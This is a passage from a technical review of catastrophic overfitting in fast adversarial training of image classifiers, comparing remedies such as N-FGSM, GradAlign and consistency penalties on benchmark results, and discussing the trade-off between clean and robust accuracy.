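Wei and colleagues instead studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they recorded how much each feature contributed to that class's score on attacked images, then added up the positive cosine similarities between classes. When a network trained with multi-step attacks was at its most robust, this sum was 25.6. In single-step training, the sum also rose at first, but it was 2.1 after the collapse. They concluded that forgetting shared features is a mechanism behind catastrophic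 overfitting.

The evidence for that is correlational, and the causation may run the other way. The score is computed from images under attack, and a network that misclassifies almost all of them will have disrupted feature contributions whatever caused the errors. Wei and colleagues also expect shared features to fade gradually, because they raise the scores of wrong classes and so stop helping once the training loss is low. That fits the slow decline in multi-step training, where the score fell to 9.0 and robust accuracy remained 42.5%, but it doesn't explain why single-step training fails within a hundred batches.

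A third proposal comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations become weak backdoor triggers for the correct class. A backdoor is a hidden association that makes a network output a chosen label whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Their argument develops the idea of label leaking.

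Their main experiment added a penalty that discouraged perturbations for images of the same class from resembling each other. At ε = 16/255, single-step training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the penalty, accuracy was 14.76%. The penalty also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100, in a second network and with a second training method. This intervention is less direct than adding a pattern to the data, because the penalty may stabilise training for reasons unrelated to triggers. The printed formula is also a problem, because it applies the penalty to the sign of the gradient. The sign's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty could change the weights only if the implementation substituted some other gradient.

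Other results from Zhao and colleagues fit the trigger account poorly. In all eight collapsed networks they tested, accuracy was lower on test images attacked with FGSM than on images with only the starting perturbation (76.62% compared with 83.16% in one network). It should have been higher if the perturbations carried useful class information. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. Triggers may still contribute, especially on training images and in networks that leak labels, but a network can collapse simply because the attack has become ineffective.

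### Does the training loss reward the collapse?

Pan argues that the collapse hardly lowers the training loss, although it should if it is a shortcut. Pan also argues that the weights drift into the collapsed region because nothing in the loss prevents this.

The argument relies on a running average of the weights, which moves only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update. Because it changes so slowly, this average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan took 12 pairs of average and current weights, six from before the collapse and six from after, and moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the average. On the six later paths, robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69% to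 77%, mostly after the first 60% of the distance.

Moving the weights directly is a stronger test than watching them change during training. It shows that the training loss stays nearly flat along a path from a robust network to a collapsed one, so no loss barrier separates them. It doesn't show that the weights reached the collapsed region by chance.

There is reason to doubt this, because the paths start from the average, which often has a lower loss than the individual weights in it. The collapsed weights could therefore be better than the weights from a few hundred batches earlier without being better than the average. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed suggests such an improvement.

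The scale of the loss also makes changes look small. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which in its standard form sets the target probability to 64% for the true class and 4% for each of the other nine. The cross-entropy then can't fall below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability scores 2.30. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a change of 7.5% covers between an eighth and a fifth of the range between these two values.

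Pan reports that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually pulls the running average with it. We would expect such a bias if the change lowered the training loss even slightly, but not from random drift, which has no preferred direction.

The drift account is therefore more convincing about why a collapsed network doesn't recover than about why it collapsed. If it is limited to explaining the lack of recovery, it is compatible with the shortcut account. Easy features would draw the network towards the collapsed region, and once the attack fails, no part of the loss would push it back. The attack fails because the network loses its linearity, and distorted boundaries are one form of this change. Forgetting shared features is more likely a consequence of the collapse than a cause. The main remaining disagreement is whether the training loss drives the weights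 towards collapse or merely allows them to drift there. Measuring the unsmoothed training loss from batch to batch could help to settle this.

### What is left for the mixing weight

Pan describes the training attack after the collapse as having no effect, so that the procedure in practice trains on clean data. Zhao and colleagues found the same on training images, where collapsed networks were at least as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. If the adversarial loss A equals the clean loss C, the mixed objective becomes

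α·C + (1 − α)·A = C,

whatever the value of α. In the one-value example with the dip in the middle, the clean and FGSM losses are both 0.313, so the mixed loss is 0.313 at every α. The worst-case loss is 0.826.

The two losses can still have different gradients with respect to the weights, so α may keep some influence over clean accuracy. One collapsed CIFAR-100 network from Zhao and colleagues, trained without clean images, correctly classified 52.36% of test images with the starting perturbation added but only 39.40% of clean ones. Including a clean loss term would probably have narrowed that gap. But both terms now measure performance on harmless inputs, so α can only shift accuracy between the two kinds.

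Before the collapse, a clean loss term could either delay it or encourage it. A larger α reduces how much the total loss falls when the network defeats the attack, which might delay the collapse. But clean accuracy rose by seven points during Pan's 100 batches, so the clean loss probably fell, and a larger α would then encourage the collapse. The single-step runs by Wong and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues all used α = 0, so they can't show which effect is larger.

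## What prevents catastrophic overfitting, and at what cost in clean accuracy?

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch at the end of each epoch. When accuracy on that batch suddenly fell, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop.

Early stopping loses the benefit of the remaining epochs. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD-50 for random-start training with early stopping, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training. They also found that early stopping often lowered clean accuracy substantially. The other remedies aim to let training run to the end.

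### More noise and no clipping

In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) made two changes to the random start and called the result N-FGSM. They drew the noise η from a wider range, between −k and k with k = 2ε, and they did not clip the perturbation back into the ε-box:

x_adv = x + η + s · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)), with s = ε.

The two changes depend on each other, because clipping can cancel the gradient step. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the noise moves a pixel by +12/255. A step of +8/255 takes it to +20/255, and clipping brings it back to +8/255, the same value it would have if the noise were clipped and no step were taken. With k = 2ε, this happens to about a quarter of the pixels. De Jorge and colleagues therefore treat the noise as data augmentation and start the attack from the noisy image.

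If the gradient's sign is roughly independent of the noise, N-FGSM changes each pixel by a root-mean-square amount of √(k²/3 + s²), where k is the noise bound and s is the step size. This is 1.53ε at the default settings. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by only ε, so shorter perturbations cannot explain why N-FGSM avoids catastrophic overfitting. Larger steps without noise did not help, and larger steps needed more noise. At ε = 8/255 with k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD-50, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%.

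Noise lowers clean accuracy less than a signed step of similar size, because random changes mostly cancel. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, N-FGSM still had lower clean accuracy than the random start (47.56% versus 50.81%), but its accuracy under PGD-50 was higher (26.28% versus 25.12%). At 6/255, their clean accuracies differed by at most 0.03 points, and N-FGSM was slightly more robust (17.12% versus 16.49%).

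Plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% at 6/255. In the earlier run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGSM did not collapse at that perturbation size, but FGSM with a random start did. With results this inconsistent, one successful run is weak evidence that a remedy works.

### Adapting the step to the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size during training, in a method called SORA. Let g be the input gradient at the noisy starting point, p its sign, and g′ the input gradient after the step. They compute

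v = (p · g′) / Σᵢ|gᵢ|,

which is the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. A linear loss gives v = 1. If the loss is quadratic along this direction, its slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero at a distance of s/(1 − v). For v < 1, that is where the loss is highest.

The previous section's example of a dip in the margin, M(t) = 1 − 5t + 5t² with ε = 1, shows how this can help. The slopes of the loss at the start (t = 0) and end (t = 1) of the FGSM step are equal and opposite, so v = −1. The formula then gives a step of 1/2, which reaches the bottom of the dip.

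SORA replaces the numerator with a constant and caps the result:

s* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)).

The method uses a running average of v from earlier batches. Computing g′ takes almost no extra work because the backward pass for the weight update can continue to the input. Each pixel then gets its own step, drawn uniformly between 0 and s*. As in N-FGSM, the final perturbation can fall outside the ε-box.

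At ε = 8/255, the step reaches its cap whenever v is at least 0.68. On CIFAR-10, the step was at its cap for nearly the whole run, so the curvature formula had almost no effect, and random noise with random step sizes was enough.

On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the formula lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23% and raised clean accuracy from 84.69% to 89.93%. In the main comparison on that dataset, SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 74.86% and 1.90%. N-FGSM's default noise therefore does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting.

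Teymourian and colleagues gave each competing method the single best configuration from earlier work. They report tuning those methods further and finding no configuration that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. Nobody has yet tested SORA in the independent benchmark described below.

### Penalising misaligned gradients

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, keeps the FGSM attack and adds a penalty that encourages the loss to stay nearly linear inside the ε-box:

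J(x_adv) + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η))],

where η is uniform noise within the box and λ sets the strength. Each update takes four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient at the clean image and at a noisy copy.
2. Compute the cosine between the two gradients.
3. Compute the loss on the FGSM-perturbed image and add the penalty.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

The last step is slow because the penalty contains gradients, so differentiating it requires backpropagating through a backward pass. On average, this made training take three times as long as plain FGSM.

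The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so shrinking them does not reduce it. In the dip example, where the input is a single number, the cosine is +1 for the three quarters of the box below t = 0.5 and −1 for the rest. The average penalty is therefore 0.5, compared with zero for a linear loss. GradAlign can detect the dip even though the FGSM loss equals the clean loss.

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Its clean accuracy matched that of PGD-10 training. De Jorge and colleagues had more trouble with it on a wide network, where they had to strengthen the penalty for CIFAR-100 and found no competitive setting for SVHN at ε = 6/255 and above. Some of those runs produced networks that gave nearly the same answer for every image.

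### Penalising attacks that lower the loss

An attack should raise the loss, but in a distorted network it sometimes lowers it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the results abnormal adversarial examples and links them to the onset of the collapse. Training on them further distorts the decision boundary, which in turn produces more of them. Lin's method, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), suppresses them with a penalty. A minimal version would be

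J(x_adv) + λ · max(0, J(x + η) − J(x_adv)),

which is zero whenever the attack step raises the loss. Lin also tracked how many abnormal examples appeared and how much the network's confidence and class scores changed on them.

Checking this condition takes much less computation than GradAlign because it compares losses instead of differentiating gradients. But the check can miss distortions. In the dip example, the loss is 0.313 both before and after the FGSM step, so this minimal penalty is zero even though the network is wrong in between.

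### Keeping clean and attacked outputs consistent

GAT (guided adversarial training) and NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training) penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. As Teymourian and colleagues describe them, GAT uses a Euclidean penalty and NuAT uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Pan combines both ideas:

J(x) + m · ‖z_c − z_a‖² + (γ/B) · ‖Z_c − Z_a‖_*.

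Here z_c and z_a are the class scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and Z_c and Z_a stack those scores for a batch of B images. The weights m and γ increase during training. Computing the loss takes three forward passes: one to prepare the attack, one on the clean images and one on the attacked images.

The squared penalty treats each image separately, while the nuclear norm also depends on how the differences line up across the batch. If the scores of two images each change by one unit, the nuclear norm is √2 when they change in the same direction and 2 when they change in perpendicular directions. For a given total squared difference, the norm is lowest when the differences share a direction, so the term favours concentrated differences. Pan says the opposite, that the term penalises differences concentrated in a few directions.

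A consistency penalty can only penalize the output changes that its attack finds. In the dip example, the margin is 1 on both the clean input and the FGSM input, so the outputs match and the penalty is zero.

### The remedies under the same conditions

Researchers usually test their own remedy with their own training schedule, which makes published results hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than 20 methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18, ε = 8/255, 100 epochs, three seeds and no extra data. The table below gives some of their results. N-AAER adds Lin's penalty to N-FGSM, and LIET removes label information during training.

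| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 |
| Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 |
| N-AAER | 77.67% | 47.38% | 31 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 48 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 |
| Multi-step | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 |
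| Multi-step, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 |

GradAlign's robust accuracy is only 0.2 points higher than N-FGSM's, and it takes almost three times as long to train. Adding Lin's penalty to N-FGSM doesn't improve clean or robust accuracy. GAT has the highest clean accuracy of the single-step methods in the table. LIET and NuAT come within half a point of averaged multi-step training in less than half the training time. Pan helped to develop LIET, so a replication by another group would be useful.

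Pan and Yao say that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, the single-step methods surpass multi-step training only when the multi-step network does not use averaged weights. Averaging raised multi-step robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by three, a larger change than the difference between most of the successful remedies. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, which is hard to reconcile with their separate rows for multi-step training with and without it. The averaged multi-step network is the fairer comparison.

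### How checkpoint selection hides collapses

Plain FGSM ended with 0% robust accuracy in the earlier experiments at ε = 8/255, but its robust accuracy in this table is 37.28%. Pan and Yao measured PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images during training and kept the checkpoint with the highest score, so if a run collapsed, the table usually shows an earlier network that was still robust. Weight averaging also helps hide collapses, because Pan found that the averaged weights collapsed later than the current weights, or not at all.

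Plain FGSM's low clean accuracy of 69.17% probably comes from an early checkpoint. The networks that Wong et al. and Teymourian et al. trained to completion with FGSM had clean accuracies of about 84% to 85%.

Pan later identified 11 collapsed runs in the benchmark's released CIFAR-10 training curves and at least nine in the CIFAR-100 curves. The benchmark's tables do not report how many runs collapsed, but some collapses are visible in the spread between seeds. For example, the random start's AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with less than 0.7 for every other method in the table above.

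Selection can also choose a collapsed network if PGD-10 fails to detect the collapse. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that average and spread.

Selecting checkpoints is a reasonable way to find the best network a method can produce. It is much less useful for determining whether the method prevents the collapse. For that, the benchmark would also need to report how many runs collapsed and how robust the final networks were.

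### Harder datasets

Pan and Yao repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, using ResNet-18 variants. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 39.50% / 16.62% | 39.99% / 14.87% |
| Random start | 49.00% / 21.42% | 43.91% / 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% / 24.86% | 47.50% / 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 54.61% / 25.37% | 45.43% / 17.87% |
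| GAT | 65.52% / 22.06% | 57.33% / 11.33% |
| NuAT | 52.63% / 14.41% | 26.63% / 10.20% |
| LIET | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% |

NuAT had the highest robust accuracy of the single-step methods on CIFAR-10 but the lowest in this table on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. LIET's robust accuracy was close to that of averaged multi-step training, but its clean accuracy was about seven points lower on CIFAR-100 and three points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign took about ten hours on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than multi-step training, and was less robust than N-FGSM, which took a little over two hours.

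Pan and Yao's claim that the rankings are broadly preserved across the datasets is too generous, given the decline of NuAT and GAT. A poorly chosen penalty weight may explain part of that decline. Pan found that the combined method's accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet was only 7.80% with a nuclear-norm weight of 4.0, which had worked on CIFAR-10, but about 20.5% with a weight of 1.0.

### Do clean and robust accuracy trade off across methods?

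Pan and Yao report a pronounced trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. The CIFAR-10 results for GAT contradict this, since it beats N-FGSM by 6.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.4 points under AutoAttack. The trade-off does appear between these methods on Tiny-ImageNet, where GAT is 9.8 points higher in clean accuracy but 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack.

The full results show no general trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Across all the methods, the correlation between average clean accuracy and average AutoAttack accuracy is about 0.37 on CIFAR-10, 0.17 on CIFAR-100 and zero on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas a general trade-off would make these correlations negative.

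Methods that train badly obscure the pattern because they lose both clean and adversarial accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, three methods have clean accuracy below 40%, and the correlation without them is −0.85. That correlation comes mostly from GAT and two other methods, which have clean accuracies of 57% to 60% and AutoAttack accuracies below 12%. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is near zero without the two least robust methods.

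Comparing methods is a poor test of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because methods differ in how well they work as well as in how they balance the two. Changing one setting of one method is more informative. De Jorge and colleagues trained GradAlign with a perturbation budget larger than the 8/255 used at test time. This raised its accuracy under PGD-50 from 48.14% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.29%. Larger steps in N-FGSM also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

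### Resetting the weights

When a network trained with plain FGSM collapsed, the running average of its weights stayed robust. Pan therefore proposed a procedure, run after each epoch, that returns the weights to that average when robustness falls.

1. Measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Subtract it from the best value so far.
3. If the difference exceeds eight points, replace the current weights with their running average and continue training.

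Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and each run can have at most five. Most training procedures already measure validation accuracy and keep an average, so the rule itself adds almost no computation. Pan applied the rule to the combined consistency loss described above. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest fast methods with two forward passes and about 2 hours for multi-step training.

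On CIFAR-10, four runs with the resetting rule averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.7% clean accuracy. Averaged multi-step training had about the same AutoAttack accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Without the rule, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The other two averaged 50.67%, so resetting doesn't improve the robustness of a network that hasn't collapsed.

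Pan credits the rule with removing the collapses, but it triggered a reset in only one of the four runs that used it. Another seed collapsed without the rule and survived with it, but no reset took place, so the different outcomes must be due to chance differences between the two runs. The rule would not have detected the failure in the collapsed run, because validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2%.

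The seed that did trigger resets provides stronger evidence. Pan ran it with thresholds of eight and ten points, and the two runs were identical through epoch 18. With the eight-point threshold, the run finished at 50.61%. With the ten-point threshold, the first reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. A run reset at epoch 18 without any detection rule finished at 49.99%. Resets can therefore rescue a run if they come early enough.

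If the base method's true collapse rate is 50%, four runs in a row would all avoid collapse by chance one time in 16. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The eight-point threshold also leaves little margin for error on a new dataset, because runs that didn't collapse dipped by up to 6.5 points and collapses began with drops of at least 9.6.

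The rule failed in plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts away with the weights. The result was 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28%, which used averaged weights and checkpoint selection but no resets.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Pan's method reached 27.15% and 20.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best results of any fast method in the comparison. No resets occurred in those runs, so these results are due to the consistency loss and its retuned weights. Pan tuned those weights for each dataset but took the other methods' results from the benchmark without retraining, which may have favoured the new method.

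Zhao and colleagues also act on the weights. They repair collapsed networks by fine-tuning or partly reinitialising them, and they propose penalising unusually large weights to prevent the collapse.

### Does a clean loss term prevent the collapse?

N-FGSM, GradAlign and SORA compute the label loss only on perturbed images (α = 0). All three can avoid catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, so a clean loss term is not necessary to prevent it.

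Including a clean loss term is not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Pan's method computes its label loss entirely on clean images, yet half of its unprotected CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The method has no exact equivalent value of α because it replaces the adversarial loss with a consistency penalty. Kurakin and colleagues did use a mixed objective, with a clean weight of about 0.77, and their ImageNet network still masked its gradients.

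Penalizing differences between clean and adversarial outputs does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting by itself. De Jorge and colleagues found that GAT and NuAT, which use such penalties, collapsed at larger perturbation budgets with their default settings, but not when combined with N-FGSM's noise. At ε = 10/255, accuracy under PGD-50 was 43.34% for GAT, 41.56% for N-FGSM and 44.97% for GAT with the noise. The noise seems to keep the attack effective, and the penalty then adds some robustness.

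Pan also tried versions of the method without the separate pass over clean images. Several single-seed runs with moderate penalties reached 49.8% to 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 50.19% of the full method on the same seed. With strong penalties, all three runs failed, ending between 5% and 8% even with resets. The clean pass may therefore help prevent failure when the consistency penalty is strong. But removing it changes both where the label loss applies and what the penalty compares, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of a clean loss.

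The closest test of the mixing weight is a single CIFAR-100 run in which Pan moved part of the label loss to the attacked images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.06%, about the same as the 26.10% average for one of the ordinary settings. None of the main CIFAR-100 runs needed a reset, so this dataset could not be used to test whether the mixture prevents collapses.

A limited search found no study that varied only α in single-step training and counted how often training collapsed. Such a study would train plain FGSM at a fixed budget ε with several values of α and many seeds, then test every final network with AutoAttack, without selecting checkpoints. For each α, it should also include runs that train on the adversarial loss alone with the budget reduced to (1 − α)·ε. The two objectives are the same to first order, so a difference in collapse rates would show whether the clean loss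 does more than weaken the adversarial penalty.

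## Why does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when it avoids catastrophic overfitting. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did not overfit in this way, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is avoidable. Some argue that, for some data, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Others argue that a classifier with both exists, but current training methods don't find it.

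### A conflict in the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 900 and η = 3/√d = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time, but averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/30, so it has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations.

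An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.1y, as it would for an unperturbed input from the other class. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
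| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error e has robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · e.

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19e, where e is the clean error, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the bound, with 5% clean error and 19 · 5% = 95% robust accuracy. The averaging classifier has robust accuracy well below its bound of about 2.6%.

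The proof works because the shifted weak features are indistinguishable from those of the other class. Let a be the probability that a classifier contradicts both kinds of feature when they point to the same label. Let b be the probability that it follows the strong feature when they point to different labels. On clean inputs the weak features point to the true label, so

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

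After the shift they point to the wrong label, so following the strong feature is correct with probability p, and

robust accuracy = p·b + (1 − p)·a.

When p is at least one half, multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p·b plus at least (1 − p)·a, which proves the bound. The argument does not depend on the amount of training data or the size of the network, so increasing either cannot help on this task.

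Adversarial training is still worthwhile in this setting. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training. Training it on the worst-case loss instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p.

### What a weight does in this example

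Suppose we choose between the two classifiers in the table by their weighted accuracy, with weight α on clean accuracy and 1 − α on robust accuracy. The strong feature scores 0.95 at every α, and the averaging classifier scores 0.9987·α + 0.0013·(1 − α). The scores are equal at α ≈ 0.951. Raising α from 0.95 to 0.96 therefore switches the choice to the averaging classifier, which increases clean accuracy by about 5 points and reduces robust accuracy by about 95 points.

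Allowing other classifiers barely softens the jump. In terms of a and b, the weighted accuracy under the shift is

α + (1 − p − α)·a + (p − α)·b.

For any α between 0.05 and 0.95, the coefficient of a is negative and that of b is positive, so the best choice is a = 0 and b = 1, which means always following the strong feature. Above 0.95, using the weak features starts to help. At α = 0.951, the best rule against this shift has 99.84% clean accuracy and only about 3% robust accuracy.

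Actual training minimises losses, which change more smoothly than accuracies. Real data also contain features of many strengths, which a classifier might give up one at a time as α falls. The example shows that a small change in α can cause a large change in robustness, but it can't be used to predict whether or where that happens for a given network.

### Evidence from real images

For a linear classifier under a max-norm attack, a feature is roughly worth using only if its average product with the label exceeds ε. Tsipras and colleagues checked this on handwritten 5s and 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and it reduced the sum of absolute weights from 41.08 to 13.69. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels.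 Adding weaker pixels to this set raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, which is good causal evidence for their account, at least in a linear model.

They also tested whether clean accuracy fell because clean images were left out of training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for PGD training with half the images clean (α = 0.5) or none (α = 0). Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack with the perturbation budget used in training. Ordinary training reached 92.20% on clean images.

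| Budget ε | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |

At ε = 8/255, including clean images recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points of lost clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The results also fit the first-order argument that halving the adversarial weight is similar to halving the budget. Clean accuracy with α = 0.5 and ε = 8/255 was closer to clean accuracy with α = 0 and ε = 4/255 than with α = 0 and ε = 8/255.

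*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern among 18 ImageNet classifiers, where the more accurate ones were easier to attack. That evidence is weaker because the networks were ordinarily trained and had different architectures, so they differed in many ways besides accuracy.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Robustness need not cost clean accuracy if inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart. A classifier could then assign any input to the class with the nearest member. An input perturbed by less than ε would still be less than ε from its own class and more than ε from every other class, so the classifier would still label it correctly.

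In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this result in which the class scores also change slowly around the data. They then measured the smallest max-norm distance between differently labelled images in four datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget ε | Distance divided by ε |
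|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

In each dataset, the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image was even larger. All the distances exceed 2ε once a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They argued that the task from Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its normally distributed features can take any value, which makes its classes overlap.

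But a finite sample from that task would also pass the distance test. With d = 900 and 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels should be about 3.3 apart in the max norm, which is 16 times the budget of 0.2. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 7. In high dimensions, two random inputs almost always differ substantially in at least one feature, even if their classes overlap. The test therefore can't distinguish a dataset with an unavoidable conflict from one without.

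Yang and colleagues acknowledged that measurements on a sample don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. Their classifier also requires knowledge of every possible member of each class. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it is accurate.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offered a simpler argument for the same conclusion. If people can't see the perturbations, then human vision is a robust and accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by noting that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. In that case, human vision shows only that a robust classifier can be as accurate as people are, which may be less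 accurate than the best network.

### Fitting the training set without generalising

The experiments of Yang and colleagues are more informative than their distance measurements. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). The middle rows come from a method that combines a clean and a robust loss. For these rows, α is calculated assuming a weight of 1 on the clean loss and λ on the robust loss.

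| Training | Clean accuracy, training set | Clean accuracy, test set | PGD-10 accuracy, training set | PGD-10 accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only, α = 1 | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| λ = 0.5, α ≈ 0.67 | 99.90% | 85.11% | 75.84% | 39.58% |
| λ = 1, α = 0.5 | 99.86% | 84.61% | 82.20% | 40.89% |
| λ = 2, α ≈ 0.33 | 99.73% | 83.87% | 85.29% | 41.75% |
| Adversarial only, α = 0 | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

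The adversarially trained network in the last row correctly classified almost all the training images when they were clean and 93% of them under PGD-10, so there was hardly any trade-off on the training set. Accuracy fell on new images, both clean and attacked.

Lowering α from 0.67 to zero raised PGD-10 accuracy by 17.6 points on training images but only 3.9 points on test images. Most of the accuracy gained from the extra adversarial weight was therefore limited to images the network had already seen.

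If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the model generalises poorly, better regularisation should recover some of that accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout to adversarial training on SVHN, which raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and PGD-10 accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but slightly lowered PGD-10 accuracy, from 43.51% to 43.07%. Adding dropout to TRADES with a high penalty weight raised both accuracies on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

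A large network could also memorise a sample from the task with the strong and weak features, so a good fit to the training set doesn't rule out a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy in the data. Training on more data from the same distribution would be a better test, because a drop in clean accuracy caused by a shortage of data should shrink as the sample grows, while one caused by a conflict in the data would remain.

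### A cost from too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a shortage of data alone can cause adversarial training to reduce clean accuracy. They studied noiseless linear regression, in which the true coefficients make no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. When several sets of coefficients fit the training data, the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Training on extra, correctly labelled examples can still increase its error on clean inputs.

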